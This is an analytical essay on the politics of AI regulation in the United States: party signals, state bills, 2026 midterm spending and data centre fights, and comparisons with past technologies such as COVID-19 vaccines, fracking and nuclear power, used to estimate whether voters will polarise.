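Supporters of the bill first argued that the software could be racially biased, and opponents replied that no such bias existed. The sponsor, a Republican named Chaney, then redefined the problem as secrecy, because nobody could see how much weight the software gave each factor. Legislators also dropped a requirement to show that the software was free of bias and kept only a duty to open its records to the public.

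The head of the American Bail Coalition, a trade group for companies that insure bail, was central to drafting the bill. Software used to release defendants without bail threatens those companies, so Republicans had a business reason to vote for regulation. A witness from the American Civil Liberties Union described a lawsuit over Idaho's use of algorithms in Medicaid, the public health insurance programme. The testimony helped move the debate from crime, on which the parties had long disagreed, to the government's use of computers. The legislature passed the bill unanimously.

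Colorado's legislators divided along party lines in 2021 over a bill on how insurers use AI. Its supporters presented it as a measure against racial discrimination. Twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups testified for it, while ten insurance associations opposed it or asked for large exemptions. A year later the state passed a bill restricting the use of facial recognition by police and schools, and some Republicans who had opposed the insurance bill voted for it. Six academics testified in favour, and the companies that make the technology had few allies.

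Four cases cannot show which trigger matters most. In Idaho all four triggers favoured agreement, and Republicans sponsored the bill and controlled the legislature. The study covered only bills that became law, so it left out any that failed because the parties had already divided.

Jacobson and her colleagues also warn of "pseudo-consensus", in which agreement on light rules can hide disagreement on stronger ones. In 2019 Illinois legislators from both parties required companies to inform job applicants and get their consent before using AI to assess video interviews. In 2021 they considered a bill requiring companies to report applicants' race if they relied only on AI to choose whom to interview in person. A small group of Republicans voted against it, even though it included no penalties. Republicans may accept a mild rule because it implicitly approves the technology and heads off a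 stricter one, while Democrats may accept it as a first step. The national majorities for "more regulation" could hide the same disagreement.

### How the signals from Washington changed

President Biden signed an executive order in October 2023 that required companies developing the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. Donald Trump promised that December to cancel the order, the 2024 Republican platform repeated the promise, and he cancelled it on his first day back in office in January 2025. Three weeks later Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. The two administrations had signalled opposite views on whether the government should treat AI mainly as a danger or as an opportunity.

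Republicans in Congress did not all follow. In May 2025 the House passed Trump's tax and spending bill, which included a ten-year ban on state AI laws, with Republican votes alone. Seventeen Republican governors objected to the ban, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The one vote to keep it came from a Republican, so the gap between the parties was only 2 percentage points. But the vote exaggerated the agreement, because Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who had championed the ban, voted to remove it after a compromise with his fellow Republican Marsha Blackburn collapsed.

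Republican leaders tried a second time to add a ban on state AI laws to a bill that Congress had to pass, and failed again (Toscano and Stone, *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order telling his adviser David Sacks, an AI investor, and the head of the White House science office to propose a "minimally burdensome" national framework. The order also told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the dispute over who may regulate AI continued.

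Party leaders took clearer positions in September 2026, when the heads of several leading AI companies called for slower development. *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump blamed the warnings on "negative forces" and said, "Whoever wins AI wins." Sacks argued that companies worried about the pace could slow themselves down, and Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, agreed. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, called for urgent action, and former President Obama privately urged Democrats to make AI a top priority.

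At the end of the month Trump took a softer line. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September. The accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by boards. Trump called it "morally binding", which means no court can enforce it. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said it was only "a start", while Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility. Trump also promised a ten-person board to oversee AI safety and backed a rapid expansion of data centres, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026).

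Within a month, Republican voters heard Trump dismiss the dangers of AI and then saw him gather the companies to promise safeguards against them. He opposed binding rules throughout, but people who follow the news casually could easily have missed that.

### Republicans who disagree with Trump

More than a dozen Republican lawmakers told the broadcaster MS NOW in September that they took the risks of AI seriously, after Trump had called the dangers a "hoax". Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026) describes this as a rare departure from the president's position. Josh Hawley of Missouri, usually a firm ally of Trump, has gone further than most. His populist campaign against AI companies is exposing a split in the party, according to a Politico report summarised in Raw Story's *MAGA senator creating a mess for Trump over president's newest obsession*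 (2026). In 2025 he and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal proposed mandatory government testing of the most advanced AI models before release.

Some Republicans who are closer to business also want rules. John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, has been working with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar on a bill that would require companies to test for catastrophic risks and report them. Mike Rogers, the party's Senate candidate in Michigan, said a warning from Amodei had persuaded him that "we must slow down development".

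State Republicans have also defied the White House. In Utah, officials pressed state legislator Doug Fiefia to drop an AI transparency bill. He later attacked the industry's money in his campaign for the state senate and won his race, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026).

Vance has also changed his tone since Paris. In *Vance's "Frankenstein" AI defense is a blueprint for 2028*, a critical commentary in Salon, Galbraith (2026) calls Vance's current position a "half-skeptical act" and a model for Republicans who want to move on from Trumpism. If the party's next presidential candidate sounds worried about AI, Republican voters will have to choose between conflicting cues from their own side.

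### Democrats who disagree with each other

Democrats agree that AI is urgent but disagree about what to do. Bernie Sanders, an independent senator who sits with the Democrats, and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat in the House, want to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Their plan would also pause the development of advanced AI and make violations punishable by up to 20 years in prison. Senator Ruben Gallego wants a bipartisan committee with the power to demand documents. Senator Chris Van Hollen has called on OpenAI to submit its models for federal safety reviews.

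The disagreement began before the September warnings. In June a leading House Democrat undercut a bipartisan draft plan, and Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) describes the party as torn between compromising with Republicans and pursuing sweeping rules of its own.

Other Democrats want the industry's investment. Many of the largest AI companies are based in California, and in 2024 its governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a safety bill by the Democratic state senator Scott Wiener. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker, had also opposed the bill. Newsom signed a milder bill by Wiener a year later.

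Unions have not settled the Democrats' position on AI. Newsom twice vetoed bills promoted by the Teamsters that would have required a human driver in heavy self-driving trucks. Building unions tend to welcome data centres because their members construct them, while teachers' unions have helped to pay for campaigns against politicians friendly to the AI industry. The economic view leads to no clear prediction about the Democrats, because AI threatens jobs in some of their unions and creates work for members of others.

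Janssen (2026), in *What Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon Have in Common*, counts Sanders and Bannon, Trump's former strategist, among the "strange bedfellows" in the growing backlash against AI. They agree on little else, so if they worked together on AI, the politics would look much more like the fight over the copyright bills of 2011 and 2012, which split both parties, than the fight over climate change.

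### Data centres

Politicians have divided more clearly over data centres than over AI itself. For *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026), Newsweek rated every member of Congress on AI from 1 (sceptic) to 5 (booster), using their votes and public statements. The two parties' averages were close on safety, regulation, jobs and national security, but on data centres Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. These averages can hide splits within each party.

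Local disputes over data centers do not follow the same party line. Of the elected officials who had publicly opposed large data centers in their own districts, 55% were Republicans and 45% Democrats, partly because developers had chosen so many sites in Republican states. Data Center Watch's *Q3-Q4 2025 Update* counts hundreds of opposition groups in 42 states and at least $156 billion of projects that opponents blocked or delayed in 2025. Opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 more projects, worth around $130 billion, in the first three months of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 75 data center build-outs worth $130 billion* (2026). These totals include delays, so developers may still build many of the projects.

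Republican officials who oppose data centres often object to tax breaks and strain on the electricity grid, while Democratic officials tend to stress pollution and the use of resources, according to a Data Center Watch finding quoted by Grist. The difference matters little when both want to stop a project, but a company that gave up its tax break and built its own gas-fired power station might satisfy the Republicans and anger the Democrats.

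In November 2026, the side that wanted to limit data centres won 40 of 41 local ballot measures (Mills 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). Almost half of the measures were in Ohio, which Trump had won three times. Campaigners probably chose to hold votes where they expected to win, so the result exaggerates how one-sided opinion is, but it is hard to explain unless many Republicans voted for limits.

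Democratic candidates emphasised the subject more than Republicans did. Democrats who took a hard line on data centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, all long held by Republicans, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). In South Carolina the Democrat Annie Andrews defeated the Republican senator Darline Graham after calling her "Data Center Darline".

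Polls give different pictures of how much AI mattered to voters, depending on the question asked. In an NBC exit poll, 56% said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) concludes from exit polls that data centres were a top issue for most voters. But the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan told the event that Mills describes that AI came last among the things that drove people's votes, at 1%. Both results can be accurate, because someone who cared about prices, Trump, health care and data centres could call all four major factors but might name prices as the reason for their vote. The 1% is a better guide to what decided the election, since the 56% mostly shows how many people had noticed the issue.

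Newsweek also reports that 13 of the 15 defeated House Republicans it had counted were AI boosters. That would be evidence that boosting AI hurt them only if boosters made up a smaller share of all House Republicans in similar seats, and the article does not make that comparison. Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats, so Republicans of all kinds lost.

### Campaign money in the midterms

Rival groups of AI donors spent heavily on the 2026 elections through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan 2026) reports that they spent a total of $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. *The AI Factions* (Gage 2026), which uses a different tracker, reports $72.3 million, of which only $27.9 million came from the side that wants light regulation.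 The table uses both sources.

| Group | Main donors | Aim | Results in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife | A single, light national law that overrides state laws | Lost all three competitive races it entered, each time with a Republican; won mostly in safe seats |
| Public First | Anthropic, its chief executive and some of its staff | Stronger safeguards | Its Democrats won; its Republicans mostly lost |
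| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | AI workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors | To make the AI industry's money a liability for candidates | All ten candidates they opposed lost, nine of them Republicans |

Leading the Future and Public First each have one arm that backs Democrats and another that backs Republicans. Public First's winners included Wiener, who won a House seat, and the Republican senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska. Leading the Future helped the Florida Democrat Jared Moskowitz to win. The two networks' records are weak evidence of what voters thought of AI, because a group that backed both parties was likely to see its Democrats win and its Republicans lose in a year with such a strong swing to the Democrats.

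The two networks' most expensive contest was the Democratic primary for a House seat in New York, on which they spent more than $20 million. Leading the Future opposed Alex Bores, co-author of the state's AI safety law, and Public First backed him. He lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so neither network could claim that voters had rejected the other's position.

The two networks disagree about AI policy. In the Illinois primaries in March, however, committees from both opposed progressive Democrats who wanted heavier regulation and higher taxes on the rich, according to Fortune (2026).

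Many of their advertisements gave voters no cue about AI. The Texas Tribune (2026) describes one that Leading the Future's Republican arm ran for Chris Gober, a House candidate. The advertisement called him a "Trump conservative" and a "MAGA warrior" and mentioned technology only as a way to defeat China. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) calculates from official records that only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. Campaign-finance experts told Sledge that the donors had realised how unpopular AI had become.

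Most AI money comes from donors who want friends in both parties, as farm and food companies do, so it does not fit the economic view of how parties divide. Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together fit it better. Part of their money comes from unions and Democratic donors, and all but one of their targets were Republicans. If such groups grow while the investors behind Leading the Future move closer to Trump, AI money will start to divide along party lines.

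### Anthropic's dispute with the administration

Trump's officials have also treated Anthropic as a political opponent. The dispute over its safeguards against surveillance and autonomous weapons began early in 2026, when the Defense Department demanded the right to use the company's models for any lawful purpose. After Anthropic refused, Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, the department declared the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. In September Basu described Amodei as a "MAGA bogeyman".

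The quarrel ties caution about AI to a company the president dislikes, which gives Republican voters a reason to distrust the warnings. But it has not made Anthropic a Democratic organisation. The company gave $40 million to a nonprofit linked to Public First, whose committees support candidates of both parties. Sledge reports that Anthropic barred the use of its donations in elections, although Amodei gave $1 million of his own money to the network. Amodei also signed Trump's accord, and Rogers cited Amodei's warning while running as an ally of Trump.

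### What voters think of the messages without the names

Toscano and Stone tested how the arguments sound to people who do not know who made them. They surveyed nearly 6,200 Americans for the Institute for Family Studies, a research group that opposes a federal ban on state AI laws. The sample combined a national survey with larger groups from five Republican states and Michigan. Respondents read unattributed quotations from five public figures in random order.

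| Speaker | What the quotation argued | Voters who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Pope Leo XIV | Builders of AI must cultivate moral discernment | 60% |
| Josh Hawley | AI works against the working man and empowers a rich elite | 44% |
| Sam Altman | AI will speed up scientific progress and improve life enormously | 38% |
| David Sacks | The US should cut red tape and build the most AI infrastructure | 35% |
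| Marc Andreessen | AI may be the best thing civilisation has made, and developing it is a moral duty | 32% |

The pope's quotation was the most popular, but this proves little, since few people would say that engineers should do without moral judgement. The other four quotations were more contestable. The most hostile of these was the most popular, although it came from a Republican senator, and the one from Trump's adviser was less popular. About as many people agreed with Andreessen's quotation as disagreed with it (31%).

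For each quotation, 44% of respondents neither agreed nor disagreed. Altman's drew 38% agreement and 18% disagreement, and Sacks's drew 35% and 21%. A party cue could most easily sway the people who took no side, but the experiment deliberately left such cues out. A version that named Hawley to half of the respondents and Trump to the other half would show how much the speaker matters.

In a second experiment, Toscano and Stone told each person about one candidate, whose party and position on AI they assigned at random, and asked whether the position made the person more or less likely to vote for the candidate. Supporters of both Trump and Kamala Harris favoured candidates of their own party who would make AI companies liable for harm to children. Republicans nationally were roughly neutral about a federal ban on state AI laws, but those in Michigan and Louisiana were much less willing to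 vote for a candidate who supported one. Toscano and Stone advise caution about such answers, because people are poor judges of what would change their vote. Even so, the results suggest why a Republican such as Fiefia could risk defying the White House.

### Whether the signals are clear enough to split the public

In the simplified version of Zaller's model, attentive people ended up 40 points apart when the parties' leaders took opposite sides. The model can also show what happens when one party's leaders are divided. Suppose that the subject is strict regulation of AI and that each party's leaders again send 25 messages. Democratic leaders all favour it, but 10 of the 25 Republican messages come from people like Hawley who also favour it. An attentive person still receives 20 messages from each side, accepts all of their own party's and accepts a fifth of the other party's. The share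 in favour is then:

Democrats: (8 + 20 + 1.6) ÷ 40 = 74%

Republicans: (8 + 8 + 4) ÷ 40 = 50%

The gap falls to 24 points, and half of the attentive Republicans favour regulation. The split of 15 messages to 10 is invented, and real Democrats disagree among themselves too. But the calculation shows why one president, however prominent, may not be enough to produce a gap as wide as the one on climate change.

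Politicians have sent voters the clearest signals on data centres, where members of Congress have already divided and Trump has clearly taken a side. These signals are probably not strong enough to split voters on the issue, because Republican officials who live near the sites often contradict the president and people can judge a local project for themselves. On the dangers of advanced AI, voters depend much more on what leaders tell them, but Republican leaders contradict each other and Democratic leaders have not agreed on a policy. The signals so far can plausibly account for gaps of 10 to 25 points between the parties' voters, but not for gaps of 40 to 60.

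According to *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026), Democrats won control of Congress in November, so from January 2027 their leaders will decide which AI bills come to a vote. A vote on Sanders and Casar's plan would probably divide Democrats. A vote on a narrow bill like Thune and Klobuchar's would force Republicans to choose between the president and their Senate leader. If Trump vetoed the bill and nearly all Republicans voted to uphold the veto, Republican supporters would have their first clear party cue on AI safety.

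## Whether past technologies can forecast the politics of AI

Nuclear power, GM food and the internet all had large companies behind them, and nuclear power and GM food also had determined opponents. None of them opened a gap between the parties' voters as wide as the one on climate change, so a simple forecast is that AI probably won't either. This forecast depends on three assumptions, each open to doubt: that the three technologies are typical, that the parties still behave as they did when those technologies were new, and that AI resembles them.

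### Testing the argument

The three technologies are a poor sample because all three are famous. The sample leaves out quieter cases, such as the hepatitis B vaccine, which American schools began requiring without a political fight, and nanotechnology, which never became prominent enough to cause one. Leaving these out makes a split look more likely than it is. But the sample also leaves out technologies that divided the parties quickly and widely, such as the COVID-19 vaccines, which makes a split look less likely.

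The parties are further apart than they were when nuclear power became a political issue in the 1970s, and a gap can now open quickly. In April 2009 Democrats and Republicans hardly differed on federal funding for research into wind, solar and hydrogen energy. By November 2011, 83% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans supported it, according to Pew Research Center's *As Gas Prices Pinch, Support for Oil and Gas Production Grows* (2012). That 30-point gap is wider than any in recent polls on nuclear power. But disputes over GM food and net neutrality divided voters little in the 2010s, even though the parties already disagreed about most subjects.

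The weakest assumption in forecasting the politics of AI from past technologies is that AI resembles them. A nuclear reactor has one main use, while people use AI to write essays, screen job applicants, diagnose illness and guide weapons. *How do voters feel about AI?* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News survey in which 50% of voters called AI good for day-to-day life but only 37% called it good for their mental health. The state legislators surveyed in 2021 agreed across party lines about everyday uses of AI but not about its use in policing and weapons.

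Different parts of AI may therefore follow different precedents. Disputes over data centres resemble those over power stations, while disputes over chatbots resemble those over social media. Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026) describes conservative activists with ties to the Tea Party, a movement against taxes and big government, protesting against data centres that President Trump wants built. Some conservative outlets have disavowed their group, Humans First, and critics accuse it of being a front for the left. The protests and the accusations are both about data centres, so they are weak evidence of how Republicans would react to rules on chatbots.

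### Whether one accident would turn the public

Another forecast based on nuclear power is that a single disaster would turn Americans against AI. Just Security's *The United States Must Avoid AI's Chernobyl Moment* (2025) makes this argument most fully. It notes that more than half of Americans supported expanding nuclear power in the early 1970s, but nearly two-thirds opposed it by 1984, after the Three Mile Island accident. It also cites statistical analysis linking that accident to a 72% fall in reactor construction worldwide, and finds that countries were over 90% less likely to build nuclear plants after Chernobyl.

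The construction figures do not measure public opinion, since companies also stop ordering reactors because of high costs, high interest rates or slow growth in electricity demand. American support for nuclear power had been falling for years before Three Mile Island, so the accident cannot explain the whole change between the early 1970s and 1984.

Pew's 2012 report allows a cleaner test because pollsters had asked about offshore drilling shortly before the April 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico.

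| Survey | Favour more offshore drilling |
|---|---|
| February 2010, before the spill | 63% |
| June 2010, during the spill | 44% |
| March 2011 | 57% |
| March 2012 | 65% |

American support for offshore drilling fell by 19 points after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010 and recovered completely within two years, helped by rising petrol prices. Support for nuclear power also recovered a little after the Fukushima accident, from 39% in March 2011 to 44% a year later. A disaster involving AI would probably cause a sharp drop in support for AI, but the drop might not last.

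But governments can act while the public is still frightened, and their decisions can outlast the fear. Germany went on to close all 17 of its reactors after Fukushima. Just Security's warning is therefore more convincing as a claim about law than about opinion. It also concerns overall support, which can fall without the parties dividing, as it did after Fukushima.

### COVID-19 vaccines

Democrats and Republicans differed on COVID-19 vaccines before there was a vaccine. Fridman, Gershon and Gneezy (2021), in *COVID-19 and vaccine hesitancy*, began surveying an online panel of 1,018 Americans in March 2020, before any state had ordered people to stay at home. Democrats' attitudes to a future vaccine were more favorable, averaging 5.39 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 4.57 for Republicans. The researchers surveyed the same people every month until August, and over that time Democrats'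 attitudes held steady while Republicans' worsened.

The table shows how many people in each party said they would get vaccinated. The first row comes from the Miami Herald's *When coronavirus vaccine arrives, 72% of Americans say they'll get one*, and the September 2020 Pew figures come from Pew Research Center (2020). The last row comes from BenefitsPRO's *Partisan divide extends to COVID-19 vaccination intentions* (2023), which reports a KFF poll about an updated vaccine. The other rows come from Gallup's 2020 surveys, including the series in Gallup (2021).

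| Survey | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, April–May 2020 | 79% | 65% | 14 points |
| Gallup, July 2020 | 81% | 47% | 34 points |
| Pew, September 2020 | 58% | 44% | 14 points |
| Gallup, September 2020 | 53% | 49% | 4 points |
| Gallup, November 2020 | 75% | 50% | 25 points |
| Gallup, December 2020 | 83% | 45% | 38 points |
| KFF, September 2023 | 70% | 24% | 46 points |

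In Gallup's polls, the gap between Democrats and Republicans in willingness to get a COVID-19 vaccine nearly vanished in September 2020, after Trump began to suggest that one might be ready by Election Day. Republicans became more willing, and Democrats, many of whom feared a rushed approval, became much less willing. By December the gap was wider than it had been in July.

Actual vaccinations then divided the parties within months. KFF (2021) reports that 43% of adults were unvaccinated in April 2021, of whom 42% were Republicans or leaned that way and 36% were Democrats or leaned that way. In October 27% were unvaccinated, and the shares were 60% and 17%. Republicans and leaners made up 41% of all adults. If Democrats and leaners made up 45%, the October figures give:

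Republicans unvaccinated = 27% × 60% ÷ 41% = 40%

Democrats unvaccinated = 27% × 17% ÷ 45% = 10%

The same sum for April gives 44% and 34%, so the gap grew from about 10 points to about 30 in six months. The pattern is weaker across counties because each contains voters of both parties. The gap in vaccination rates between Biden-voting and Trump-voting counties grew from 2.2 points in April to 12.9 in mid-September, according to Brookings' *For COVID-19 vaccinations, party affiliation matters more than race and ethnicity*.

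Both identity and party leaders seem to have mattered. Gallup notes that Republicans have been less positive than others about several vaccines, going back to one for Asian flu in 1957. But *Endorsements vs. information* reports an October 2020 experiment in which reading that Trump endorsed the vaccine lowered people's willingness to get it by 9 points on average and widened the gap between the parties. An endorsement from Anthony Fauci, a government infectious disease expert, raised willingness by 5.5 points, and the effect did not differ by party.

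### Stem cells, fracking and electric cars

Scientists obtain embryonic stem cells from human embryos and hope to grow replacement tissue from them. President George W. Bush restricted federal funding for the research in 2001, yet from 2002 to 2004 Democrats and Republicans were almost equally likely to call it morally acceptable, according to Gallup (2007). *Stem Cells Divide Republicans and Democrats* (McMurray) describes how the research then became an issue in the 2004 presidential campaign. In May 2005, 72% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans called it acceptable. The gap was 27 points in 2007 and 33 in 2009, when the figures were 74% for Democrats and 41% for Republicans, according to Baptist News Global.

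The timing supports the leadership view, although Bush's restrictions alone had not divided voters. Gallup found that the public was paying only average attention to the debate in 2005, so the issue did not need to be exceptionally prominent to divide them.

Fracking, which releases oil and gas by pumping water, sand and chemicals into shale, divided the parties before most people knew much about it. In March 2012 only 26% of Americans had heard a lot about fracking and 37% had heard nothing. Among those who had heard of it, 73% of Republicans and 33% of Democrats were in favour, according to Pew's report on gas prices. This suggests that a technology can divide voters before it becomes prominent. People probably judged fracking by what they already thought of oil companies and the environment. In 2024, 68% of Republicans and 23% of Democrats wanted more fracking, a gap of 45 points (Tyson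 and Kennedy 2024, *How Americans feel about hydraulic fracturing for oil and gas*).

In March 2026, 47% of Democrats and 17% of Republicans told Pew they would seriously consider an electric car as their next vehicle. The parties differed by 39 points on whether the government should encourage electric cars (Pew Research Center's *How appealing are electric vehicles and hybrids to Americans?* (2026)). Gallup's *U.S. Electric Vehicle Interest Steady at Lower 2024 Level* (2025) found a 40-point gap on a broader question about owning or ever buying one. But 55% of Republicans were open to a hybrid, which also runs on petrol, while 31% were open to a fully electric car.

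The division over electric cars is older than the recent political fights about them. *Political Ideology and U.S. Electric Vehicle Adoption* (Davis, Li and Springel, 2026) finds that about half of all new electric cars from 2012 to 2023 went to the 10% most Democratic counties, and that this pattern was largely stable. Lack of knowledge doesn't explain the gap well, since Democrats and Republicans in the paper's survey scored about the same on questions about the cars. The gap could shrink. *Republican opposition to EVs may be softening, poll finds* (Ferris, 2026) reports a November 2025 poll in which Republican hostility seemed to be easing, and Democrats' interest has fallen by 11 points since 2022.

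### A rough base rate

The eighteenth-century mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule for estimating a chance from a few past cases. If k out of n past technologies divided the parties, the chance that the next one will is:

(k + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

The rule treats every underlying rate between 0% and 100% as equally likely before anyone has looked at the cases. Its estimate therefore starts at 50% and never reaches 0% or 100%, even if all the cases in a small sample go the same way.

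If a technology counts as dividing the parties when most polls on the technology itself have found a partisan gap of at least 25 points, then COVID-19 vaccines, stem cells, fracking and electric cars count, while nuclear power, GM food and the internet do not.

| Cases counted | Divided | Total | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power, GM food and the internet | 0 | 3 | 20% |
| Those three plus the four newer cases | 4 | 7 | 56% |
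| The same seven, with nuclear power as divided | 5 | 7 | 67% |
| The same seven, with stem cells as undivided | 3 | 7 | 44% |
| The same seven, counting only gaps above 40 points | 2 | 7 | 33% |
| The same seven plus nanotechnology and the hepatitis B vaccine | 4 | 9 | 45% |

Reclassifying one of the seven cases moves the estimate by 11 percentage points, and nuclear power is a borderline case. The internet is a judgement call too, because voters agree about the network itself but disagree sharply about what social media companies should delete. Even if every classification is right, the rule's assumptions imply a 90% probability that the underlying rate is between about 29% and 81%.

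The estimate depends more on the choice of cases than on the arithmetic. Adding twenty technologies that nobody fought over, such as microwave ovens and digital cameras, would change it to 5 ÷ 29, or 17%. The seven cases are a better comparison than those technologies because AI is already prominent and disputed. But the seven are not independent of one another, since the disputes over fracking and electric cars both grew out of the parties' older disagreement over energy and climate. The estimate is good enough to reject confident forecasts in either direction, but it supports little beyond that.

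### How earlier forecasts have done

Several people tried to predict the politics of AI before the parties' positions were clear. Odd anon, a pseudonymous commenter on an effective altruism forum, thought that if AI became partisan, the right would probably favour safety more than the left "unless something changes a lot". Two polls supported this. In an Ipsos poll, 70% of Trump voters and 60% of Biden voters agreed that AI could put humanity's future at risk. In a Monmouth poll, 31% of Republicans and 21% of Democrats were very worried that AI could threaten human existence.

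Democrats had been less worried about AI than Republicans. After Trump returned to office, the two parties were equally worried in a June 2025 survey by Pew Research Center (2025), and Democrats then became the more worried party.

Polls about regulation would have been a better guide than polls about worry. Fox News' *Regulate AI?* reported an early poll of registered voters in which 82% of Democrats and 71% of Republicans said it was important for the federal government to regulate AI. Democrats have remained more in favour of regulation than Republicans, while the party more worried about AI has changed. Attitudes to regulation are older than AI and probably harder to change than a first impression of a new technology.

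The forum post *AI politics polarization and chaos* reasoned from economic interests instead. It predicted that AI would fit "seamlessly" into the existing divide because it would threaten the jobs of mostly liberal professionals while helping business owners and manual workers. It correctly predicted that Democrats would become the more worried party, and employed Democrats are more afraid for their jobs. But the fit is not seamless, because some Republican senators attack the AI companies and some Republican districts reject data centres. Leicht, in *AI & Jobs*, also expected Democrats to campaign against AI over jobs, and Republicans to defend their coalition by pointing to blue-collar work and economic growth. In the midterms, Democrats emphasised data centres at least as much as jobs.

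Other writers declined to pick a side. In November 2025 Semafor's *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* described worries about AI as widespread and "without an anchor in one party". A month later, in *Which party will lead the fight to rein in AI?*, the liberal columnist Goldberg (2025) was surprised to find herself agreeing about AI with the right-wing commentator Matt Walsh. Their caution about voters still looks reasonable a year later.

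Congress moved faster toward a party divide over AI. NOTUS's *I Tried to Document How Every Member of Congress Feels About AI* sorted 256 members by their public statements and bills. Nearly 70% of Republicans were generally positive about AI and nearly 60% of Democrats were generally critical, while fewer than 15% of each party took the opposite view. The categories are subjective, and about a dozen Democrats moved from "critical" to "mixed" after the reporter asked whether members agreed with their ratings, which lowered the Democratic figure by about 9 points. Newsweek's ratings by topic showed a wide gap between the parties only on data centres. The parties in Congress may therefore differ more in their tone about AI than in what they would do about it.

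Some forecasts are hard to score. Schneier on Security's *How AI Could Drive the 2026 Midterm Elections* (2025) predicted that one party, probably the Republicans, would be the main user of AI in the 2026 campaigns. This forecast is about campaign methods, and a party could use AI heavily even if its voters disliked it.

### Whether advocates can prevent a split

People who want stronger safeguards on advanced AI disagree about whether to try to keep the subject out of party politics. Some believe they can, and one forum participant recommends describing AI safety as a technical problem that affects everyone's children, much as campaigners described the hole in the ozone layer. In the same post, the participant advises releasing research to journalists of different political leanings at the same time, holding yearly briefings for both parties, and setting up a confidential incident database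 like the one used in American aviation. The participant also recommends a neutral relationship with campaigners against biased AI, whom many people associate with the left.

*AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* similarly argues that AI safety advocates should avoid arguing in public about other causes. It warns that the movement's demands already sound partisan, since regulating technology companies sounds left-wing and beating China sounds right-wing, and that taking up other causes would make this worse at a time when Republicans hold the presidency.

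Some evidence suggests that these choices matter. Fauci's endorsement did not split the parties in 2020, and the state AI laws that won support from both parties avoided most of the partisan triggers that Jacobson and her colleagues identify. But a messenger cannot stay neutral if politicians attack him, and many Republicans soon attacked Fauci. The ozone example also makes the strategy look more promising than it is, because chemical companies could sell substitutes for the gases that damaged the ozone layer, while AI companies have no substitute for more capable AI.

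An experiment may soon show whether the way people think about AI affects what they want done about it. Wang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, registered a trial with 600 to 800 participants. Some reflect on their economic group, some on their cultural group and some on neither. All then divide $100 among four organisations that deal with different economic and social consequences of AI, and answer questions about inequality, job retraining, national security and discrimination. Wang planned to finish in November 2026 and has not published results. Even with 800 people, the trial can reliably detect only differences of about half a standard deviation or more between two identity groups' responses, so a null result would not prove that framing has no effect.

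Other advocates think a split is coming whatever they say. One argument is that the industry's supporters have already sided with the right, so its critics will naturally gather on the left, and a small movement cannot change this. *AI politics polarization and chaos* advises safety advocates to join liberal groups early so that they can help set the agenda. *The current AI strategic landscape* describes a fight between left and right as very harmful and almost inevitable, and suggests ways to interest conservatives without pretending to be conservative.

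Whether the advice to join the left is sound depends on who will hold power, and Trump will still be able to veto bills from the new Democratic Congress. Allying with one party also makes the predicted split more likely, as Republicans' reaction to Democratic leadership on climate change suggests. The pessimists' stronger point is that most of the relevant signals will come from presidents, candidates and companies, whom advocates cannot control.

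### Whether divided issues still produce laws

How much a party split on AI would matter depends on whether Congress can still legislate after one, and it sometimes can. Congress reached a compromise on GM food labels after two votes that split largely by party, and it passed the law on intimate images almost unanimously, although NOTUS found that Congress divided on AI. Yglesias and Bazelon's account of Secret Congress suggests that narrow, little-noticed measures have the best chance of passing. Voters show a similar pattern on gun control, where majorities of both parties support keeping guns from people under domestic violence restraining orders.

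Stem cells are a less encouraging precedent. Congress passed bills to loosen the funding limits in 2006 and 2007, and Bush vetoed both, although 64% of Americans opposed the second veto. Half of Republicans supported that veto, and he needed only enough votes in Congress to block an override. The main restrictions stayed in place until President Obama lifted them by executive order in 2009. If a Democratic Congress sends Trump an AI safety bill in 2027, he could also veto it and avoid an override, even if most voters want the bill.

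When the parties are divided on an issue, the policies that pass may not last. Congress expanded tax credits for electric cars in 2022 without a single Republican vote, and a Republican Congress ended them three years later. Biden's executive order on AI lasted less than fifteen months. Reversals like these are especially damaging for rules on advanced AI, because a company has little reason to plan around a testing requirement that it expects the next president to cancel.
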